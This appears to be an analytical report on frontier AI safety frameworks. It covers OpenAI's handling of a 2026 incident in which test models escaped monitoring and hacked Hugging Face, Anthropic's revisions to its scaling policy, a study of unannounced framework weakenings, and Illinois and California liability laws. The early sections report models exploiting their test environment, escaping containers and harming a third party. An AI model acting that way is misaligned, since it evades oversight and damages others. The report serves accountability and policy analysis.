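On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave a partial answer, stating that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and not Critical. It also said that OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the break-ins. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and was the first model to receive that label. OpenAI had therefore not given the label to the research model that did most of the damage in July. Publishing the advisory group's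 assessment of that model, with its reasons, would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about the wording.

### Warnings and missing monitors

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) partly explains the July incident. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and on its main training runs, which it considered the most dangerous activities. It did not monitor every test or training run in which a model could use tools. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

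The company had also received warnings. An internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

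OpenAI at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it came to see the cause as models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Training had sometimes rewarded the models for exploiting their own test environment. The technical report also concludes that the protections in OpenAI's public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

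Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two independent research organizations published their own findings on the same day as OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report treated the problem as mostly routine and did not quote what its employees had been thinking. Without the employees' reasoning, one cannot tell whether anyone relied on a threshold when deciding not to watch the models or stop the test.

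### Where a minimum was treated as enough, and where it was not

OpenAI's February decision about autonomy comes closest to treating a minimum as sufficient. GPT-5.3-Codex showed no long-range autonomy on substitute tests that OpenAI did not consider robust, and the company treated this result as enough to do without a safeguard. However, OpenAI promised better autonomy tests and better internal monitoring in the system card, which suggests that it knew the result was weak evidence.

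Pachocki's explanation for the missing monitoring in July is similar, since a low estimate of a model's ability was a reason not to monitor it. But nothing public shows that the estimate came from a formal finding that the model was below a threshold. It may have been an unwritten assumption, in which case the framework had little to do with the lack of monitoring.

OpenAI's 2025 framework names the possibility that a model might get around sandboxing or monitoring, but OpenAI did not anticipate that this would happen during tests of a research model. The framework required safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, and such tests may not count as deployment. OpenAI could therefore have complied fully with the misalignment requirement and still left those tests unmonitored.

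The framework's testing method also contributed to the exposure. Testers are supposed to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, so they can find out what a determined attacker could get from it. This makes the measurement more accurate, but it means that the model is least restrained while the company is still finding out how dangerous it is. OpenAI switched safeguards off for the test, before it had any result, whereas in the earlier worked example the rule increased risk because managers withdrew other safeguards after a pass.

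OpenAI may have breached its framework by letting the test continue after June 27. In the framework, OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, and an appendix gives "trying to escape a container" as an example of evidence that a model does not reliably follow instructions. The staff on call considered the alert, but only the company's records could show whether anyone then carried out the promised review. OpenAI might also argue that the promise covers deployments and not tests.

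Neither dispute shows much sign of the withdrawn effort, *w*. OpenAI had been expanding its internal monitoring since 2025, and the July tests seem never to have had the monitoring that would have caught the problem. One possible exception is a Financial Times report, covered in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if the report is accurate, nothing links the change to a model having stayed below a threshold.

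### What the thresholds achieved

The decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High is the best evidence in the framework's favour. Nothing had gone wrong yet, the evidence was mixed, and OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results as a reason to wait. But the company had written down in advance what would count as a warning, so good scores led it to start work it might otherwise have postponed. OpenAI says the framework had a similar effect in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level in biology.

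OpenAI sacrificed more in its response to Astra. It announced the result the day after reaching it and paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By August 18 it had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now requires new monitoring of training and tests that involve tools. This monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

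The thresholds don't fully explain this. OpenAI acted on Astra less than three weeks after disclosing the break-ins, and it gives both events as reasons for slowing down. A company that had just let its models hack another business would have been under pressure to act even without a framework.

OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra either. The framework's requirement to "halt further development" applies only until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced stricter controls at the same time as the result, and work that met them could continue. The framework never defined a Critical standard, so outsiders could not check whether the new controls met it. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it labeled Astra Critical under the old version.

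Publishing the thresholds at least let Calvin and Johnston compare OpenAI's conduct with its own words, and OpenAI had to explain the difference. If the company had promised only to be careful, critics would have had little basis for either dispute.

OpenAI had said in February that it would clarify the misalignment requirement in a future version. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet Californian and European rules, but said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that a rewrite was in progress.

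OpenAI's practice has since gone beyond its written rules. According to a document it published on November 18, summarized in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. That would cover the kind of test that went wrong in July. But as of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework, and the table at the centre of the February dispute still has its original wording.

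## Anthropic's scaling policy and how company frameworks are revised

In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and the company replied that the wording was ambiguous. That month, Anthropic openly rewrote its framework and dropped a promise to pause. A company that writes its own minimum safety rules can change them, whereas Heartland could not have removed the firewall requirement from the card industry's standard.

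### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other AI company had a safety framework. It consisted largely of if-then promises. If a model became dangerous enough, for example because it could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, planning to fill them in later.

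The promise had force because Anthropic wrote that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards weren't ready. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many people who feared advanced AI took this as a compromise. They thought it acceptable for Anthropic to carry on now because it would stop later if it had to. In that sense, outsiders were already giving the company permission to continue because of the policy.

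The promise always had exceptions, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis from the research institute GovAI, traces how they grew. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

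Anthropic also softened its commitment to pause in 2024. If it couldn't put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", using substitute measures that the chief executive and another senior official could approve. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies change their frameworks, found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. The account described the commitment to adequate safeguards as unchanged. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security that the company lacked.

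### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
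| Helping expert teams make new and far worse weapons | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and warn policymakers about the likeliest routes | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
| Sabotage by AI systems that a company relies on | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
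| Doubling the speed of AI progress | Research new kinds of security, log all critical development work, test models for bad intentions | A strong argument that attackers, the company's own staff and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, but says it cannot commit to the whole right-hand column alone.

Two new kinds of document accompany the table. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic doesn't consider binding but promises to grade itself on publicly. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, has to explain how dangerous the company's models are, which safeguards protect them, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It covers some models that only Anthropic's staff use, which could have mattered in a case like OpenAI's July break-ins. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026)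 presents the company's case on misaligned models as a chain of numbered claims and lists ways the case could be wrong, including that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, must also approve it. Version 3.0 of the policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has also removed important information from the report's public version. A separate yearly review by outsiders checks whether the company followed its procedures but not whether the results were good, which Michael Power would call an audit of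 controls.

Under the old policy, passing meant that the required safeguards were in place. Under the new one, Anthropic can state in a Risk Report that the danger is high and still conclude that it should proceed. A careful reader would not mistake this approval for safety, so reification is less likely, but the approval still allows the work to continue.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave the old policy a mixed verdict when announcing the new one. The old policy's promise had pushed staff to build things they might otherwise have postponed, especially classifiers, programs that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

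The thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than Anthropic had expected. In biology, a low score on a quick test could once show that a model was not dangerous. Newer models pass most of those tests, but a high score doesn't show that a model could help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available before such studies finished. The company took precautions anyway, but because it was uncertain about the danger, it had a weak case for asking competitors and governments to do the same.

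The higher levels also looked impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was not yet achievable. Anthropic could have set easy requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It also argued that if careful companies paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace.

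Some evidence suggests that the old rules distorted the safety work. In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) describes a review of the policy's first year that found several lapses. One set of tests was three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the short interval led to rushed work.

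Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to discover that a model had crossed a threshold. Announcing a crossing could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause, while remaining uncertain brought no penalty. Gujarat's auditors had a similar reason to avoid high readings, but they were measuring other companies, whereas Anthropic was taking its own readings.

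### Broken promise or honest correction

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, but insists that it broke a promise. People had relied on that promise when they chose employers and defended the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted this hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic, recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees said the policy bound them.

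Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version at Anthropic, had expected this anger. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky pointed out that the company could always revise the policy but conceded that it could easily seem like a binding promise. Drake Thomas, another employee, went further in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. Thomas thought that staff, including Thomas, had shown poor judgment by making the commitments sound more binding than they were.

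Mowshowitz's more important argument is that only the threat of public anger enforced Anthropic's commitments. A company that misses a goal it called non-binding has much less to fear. Mowshowitz therefore expects Anthropic to invest too little in precautions now that it no longer faces having to stop.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They say Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception for careless competitors, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely, and they stress that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. But they think Anthropic could have promised to do more on its own, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals. They also worry that other companies will copy the loosening without the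 added openness.

These positions are closer than they sound, because Habryka also called the old policy unworkable and said that dropping it was right. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether publishing goals and risk assessments can have the effect that the fear of having to stop used to have.

### Matching competitors as a standard

Anthropic's policy still includes some promises to delay, but they depend on what other companies do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that could double the pace of AI progress, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the danger is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar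 cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

That leaves out the situation Anthropic fears most, a close race in which at least one company is careless. If four rivals have excellent safeguards and the fifth does not, the promise to match them no longer applies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended this by saying that stopping while others went ahead would help nobody. Mowshowitz replied that "reality does not grade on a curve".

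Matching competitors also doesn't fix a level of safety. Two companies that each promise to do as well as the other keep their promises whether their safeguards are both strong or both weak. OpenAI's framework also lets it relax safeguards if a competitor lacks them, and Zhu notes that in 2025 Google DeepMind began to let comparisons with competitors influence its release decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could each end up citing the others. Card processors also had little commercial reason to do more than their rivals, but PCI DSS requirements did not fall when one of them cut corners.

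### The research threshold after February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Allowed the Trust to request outside reviews and gave it power to approve the reviewers |
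| 3.3 | May 26 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research |

The research threshold has changed most. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to produce a detailed case about the dangers of misalignment once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this point but that it was getting harder to be sure. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement to produce the detailed case. It kept only a much higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

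The timing looks bad, but some evidence counts against that impression. Thomas said staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025, long before Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it judged that the policy did not require one.

The higher threshold soon came into question too. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the argument through Anthropic's documents. In August the company estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated 1.97 from its figures. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. On November 10, Anthropic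 stated in a stock-market filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met the threshold.

Both sides of the February argument can find support here. Anthropic relied on a forecast to announce that it had crossed the threshold, before its existing models had clearly reached it, as one would expect if the new policy had made honesty easier. But honesty was easier because admitting a crossing now required less of the company. The policy called for better logging, security research and testing, most of which was already on the Roadmap, and did not call for a pause. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose its risks, so the policy may not deserve all the credit.

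Three weeks later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) described the decision as a pause in general releases. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it down.

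Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week delay may not count as extended, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the news. The delay shows that a company can do more than its written policy requires, but the policy may not have caused it, since protesters, former employees and safety groups had all been pressing Anthropic that month.

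### How companies report their changes

Public anger can enforce a company's promises only if people notice when the promises change. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, identified twelve developers with frameworks and collected every public version that could be found. Seven of the developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions and tracked 710 commitments across them, including those that were new in the later version.

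Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what it would disclose, or what followed from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, for example, but rewording at the same strength was not. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it elsewhere, such as to a separate compliance document. Zhu counted commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another as weakened. Leaving out those mixed cases lowers the figure to 70 percent.

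The 75 percent covers only the earlier commitments that changed materially. Around 230 others stayed essentially the same, so companies weakened about 43 percent of their earlier commitments. They also added 173 new ones. If each of those counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48 percent of all material changes. That would be generous to the companies, since a new promise to publish a report may not make up for a lost promise to stop.

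Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of each change. Eight of the pairs had such an account, and those pairs contained 392 material changes, including additions. Many accounts mentioned a general subject without explaining how it had changed, so Zhu reported two figures. A change is silent on the strict reading unless the account reveals its direction, and on the lenient reading unless the account at least points to the right group of commitments.

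| Change | What the company's account told readers | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta went from not releasing "high" risk models to releasing them with safeguards | Exactly that | Identified | Identified |
| Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve | It was "adjusting the update cadence" | Silent | Identified |
| OpenAI made a commitment to outside research and government access optional | Nothing | Silent | Silent |

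On the strict reading, 64 percent of the changes were silent, and on the lenient reading, 30 percent were. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings, but this difference nearly disappears on the lenient reading. When companies loosen a promise, they seem about as likely to mention the subject as when they tighten one, but less likely to say whether the promise became weaker or stronger.

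Anthropic's record is the best in the study but also one of the more awkward. For most of its revisions, it publishes a marked-up comparison showing every change. It did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision, in which Zhu found 86 material changes. The announcement explained at length why Anthropic had dropped the pause, but Anthropic did not flag 58 of the changes on the strict reading, or 27 on the lenient one. One of these unflagged changes removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

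These numbers depend on difficult judgments. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and Anthropic language models did the reliability checks. Zhu, who wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, was the only human coder. The models agreed well on whether a change was material but much less on whether a company had announced it fully or partly. During the checks, the lenient figure fell from 53 to 30 percent and the strict figure from 67 to 64 percent, so the strict figure is more robust. Human coders who did not know the hypothesis would provide a better test.

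Zhu emphasizes that saying little about what was loosened does not show an intention to hide it. Changelog writers may just be keen to describe the new parts. Decoupling would also produce this pattern, since an organization that wants to look responsible has reason to describe what it adds and play down what it loosens.

### What scores and revisions can show

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks at a single point in time against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Even the highest-scoring company could have raised its score to 52 percent by adopting all the best practices already in the other companies' frameworks.

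A low score shows that a company has written down little of what the graders were looking for. The company may do less than it has written, or it may do more, as OpenAI does now that it monitors all internal use of its models with tools. The scores also go out of date, and Anthropic has replaced the text its score was based on. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by experts from many countries, describes how much the frameworks reduce risk in practice as uncertain.

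Neither study can show whether staff treat a framework as sufficient, because engineers might test far beyond a weak framework or stop as soon as they meet a strict one. Explicit permission in the text does not settle the question either. For example, a model made by compressing or further training one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures under a footnote in OpenAI's second framework. According to Zhu, the company's list of changes did not mention the footnote. Further training can give a model new abilities, so someone could use the footnote to justify skipping safety measures, but no public evidence shows that anyone has.

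### Evidence from inside the companies

There is little evidence about what staff do, and most of it comes from the companies. Some of it suggests that a minimum raises effort, as the card-payment studies found for people who would otherwise have paid less than the minimum. Anthropic, for example, built its weapons classifiers to meet its own ASL-3 rule. It also wrote the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 even though it had judged the model to be below a threshold, so in that case it kept looking for risks after the model had passed.

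Effort also did not obviously fall after Anthropic loosened its promises in February. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April. Mowshowitz's argument implies that safety work would be cut, but the year also brought break-ins by AI models and much more capable systems, either of which could have outweighed the effect of the weaker promises.

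Employees' accounts suggest that they disagreed about what the policy required. Hubinger had described the conditions for a pause as obvious, whereas Thomas wrote that no version made clear what a "commitment" meant and that staff relied on the drafters' intentions and something like case law. Thomas also thought that precise thresholds had led to misplaced priorities. Both were defending or regretting a position they had taken in public, but their recollections suggest that some staff knew the thresholds were a poor guide to danger.

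By April, Anthropic had met a Roadmap goal to launch ambitious security research projects, which it could do without making anything more secure. A more demanding goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. Meeting the second goal depended on a measured result, but Anthropic measured that result itself.

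The most useful evidence would be records of how much testing and monitoring each model received. If staff treat a threshold as permission, models that scored just below it should have received noticeably less of both than earlier models with almost the same scores, beyond any difference the framework itself prescribes. Companies have these records but don't publish them. Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on reported breaches of the policy, but these updates are also private. Amodei says outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's have begun working at the company. They might be able to make this comparison.

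### A minimum that its holder can rewrite

A company that fails a safety standard has to improve, find a lenient assessor or accept the consequences, unless it wrote the standard and can amend it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Reports and also propose changes to the policy. The board approves these changes after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice.

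Anthropic made some of its revisions just as a rule began to constrain it. It lengthened the interval between tests after failing to test within the original one. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state. It announced this change openly and marked it in the text, but the standard was still weaker. It also removed the entry-level researcher threshold when it could barely rule out that its models had reached it.

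Each of these changes may have been sensible. Rushed tests are worse than slightly later ones, and a small company may have no realistic way to stop a spy on its own staff. But a company trying to escape a good rule might make the same edit, and give the same explanation, as one correcting a bad rule.

Outside standards also have problems. At Heartland, PCI DSS seems to have had a gap, and the assessor probably missed violations of the standard. An outside body may take years to fix a rule that the people doing the work already know is wrong, a serious drawback when models improve every few months. Chromium's developers, like Anthropic, write their own rule, but a security team applies it to other people's code. A developer who wants an exception therefore has to convince someone who isn't waiting to ship the feature. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust have that role, and there is no public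 record of either refusing a change.

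## Laws that give safety frameworks legal effect

Since January 1, 2026, California law has required Anthropic and other large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though Anthropic can still rewrite its scaling policy if its board agrees. In spring 2026, Illinois legislators considered a bill that would protect developers with such a framework from lawsuits.

California requires companies to have a safety framework and can fine a company for breaking its own. The Illinois bill made a framework the condition for a safe harbor, a provision that protects a company from liability if it meets stated requirements.

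A company that may have to compensate people harmed by its carelessness has a reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions. A law that fines the company for breaking its safety framework leaves that reason in place, but a safe harbor, which shields the company from liability once it meets certain conditions, largely removes it. The law then treats the minimum as sufficient, even if the company's managers understand that it is only a minimum.

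### The shield in SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in February 2026. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it met three conditions:

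- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety and security protocol and adhered to it before releasing the model.
- When it released the model, it published a report summarizing its test results and what it had done about the risks.

Recklessness roughly means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so a developer that had merely been careless would keep its protection.

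The protocol must summarize the developer's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards, security and monitoring, but the bill doesn't specify how demanding any of them must be. For each threshold, the bill requires an "illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take". A developer could apparently satisfy this by writing that it might consider further safeguards. It could also skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

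A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. OpenAI had already written to California's governor about counting compliance with outside rules as state compliance (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

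### Support, opposition and a change of position

OpenAI backed SB 3444. PPC Land (2026) reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer, of OpenAI's global affairs team, testified in favour and warned against inconsistent state rules. A spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

There is a reasonable case for some protection, because a developer that could be ruined by a stranger's crime might withhold a useful model. Making the protection conditional on publishing safety plans also gives companies a reason to publish them. But California had required large developers to publish such plans since January, so Illinois would have given up a great deal for documents that mostly existed already.

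*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness is not the usual standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, which are often liable regardless of fault. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said developers would get nearly total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

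PPC Land compares the bill with American law on nuclear accidents, under which companies are responsible whatever their intent and industry-funded insurance pools compensate victims. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the pools paid about $71 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested compulsory insurance for AI companies, because insurers would have to work out how large the risks are. Weil warned against copying the nuclear system without its safety regulation, since experts know far more about preventing a meltdown than about preventing an AI catastrophe.

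By mid-May OpenAI had changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes Niedermeyer's written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Niedermeyer explained that some people had taken OpenAI's silence on that provision as an endorsement.

The explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. SB 3444 did not require anyone to publish a protocol. Publishing one was only a condition of the shield, so without the shield there would have been almost nothing left to support. Transformer also reports that the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". Still, OpenAI gave up a provision that would have been very valuable to it, and it endorsed a stricter bill in the same testimony.

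Cunningham said in April that the final version was highly unlikely to include sweeping relief from liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the official record of the bill's progress, lists no action after May 22, when the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee after missing its deadline.

### SB 315 and its audits

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the stricter bill, SB 315, before Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

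Most of the duties in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 2028, they must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security and the risks of using models internally. A company that fails to comply with its own framework violates the Act even if nobody is hurt. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

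Each of these developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* describes this as the first audit requirement of its kind in a state AI law.

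The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe, so an honest auditor could give a clean report to a developer with weak thresholds. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the reforms there.

### One disaster under both texts

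Suppose that in 2029 a developer with $2 billion in revenue releases a model after running every test its framework lists. Its testers never tried splitting a dangerous request into dozens of innocent-looking questions, although other companies had been running such tests for a year. Someone uses this method to make a biological weapon that kills 120 people. A court would find the developer careless but not reckless.

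If SB 3444 had become law, the families could not have recovered anything from the developer. If the weapon had killed 99 people, injured nobody else and done little damage to property, the bill's liability shield would not have applied and the families could have sued, so the developer would have been better off after the larger disaster.

Under SB 315, the developer would have to report the incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. It would not owe a fine, because it had followed its framework. But the Act preserves existing legal remedies, so the families could sue for negligence. They might well lose, because they would have to convince a court that the developer was responsible for what a murderer did with its product.

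The results change if the developer broke a promise.

| Invented disaster with 120 deaths | SB 3444 (proposed) | SB 315 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer ran every test it had promised | Families cannot recover damages from it | No fine for the framework; families can sue |
| Developer skipped a promised test before release | No shield; families can sue | Fine of up to $1 million; families can sue |
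| Developer stopped promised monitoring after release | Shield may survive unless the lapse was reckless | Fine of up to $1 million; families can sue |

(The fines assume a first violation. The last row reflects SB 3444's wording, which requires a developer to adhere to its protocol "prior to the release".)

SB 3444 would have enforced promises more strongly in one respect. A $1 million fine is 0.05 percent of this developer's revenue, whereas losing the shield could expose it to claims for hundreds of millions of dollars. Such a large penalty for breaking a promise gives the developer good reason to keep it, but also to promise very little.

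### California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 was the model for much of this legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). New York had passed the RAISE Act that June and rewrote it in 2026 to resemble California's law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act.

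| Rules | What they require | Maximum penalty | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and keep to it; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | No compulsory audit |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework from 2028) | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million | Yearly audit |
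| EU Code | Set criteria for acceptable risk and meet them before release; report serious incidents | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |

The EU penalties are for breaches of the AI Act, not of the Code. Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act, so it gives less protection than a true safe harbor. Under the three state laws, a company may comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Illinois, that standard must also require audits, and a company that falls short of it breaks Illinois law.

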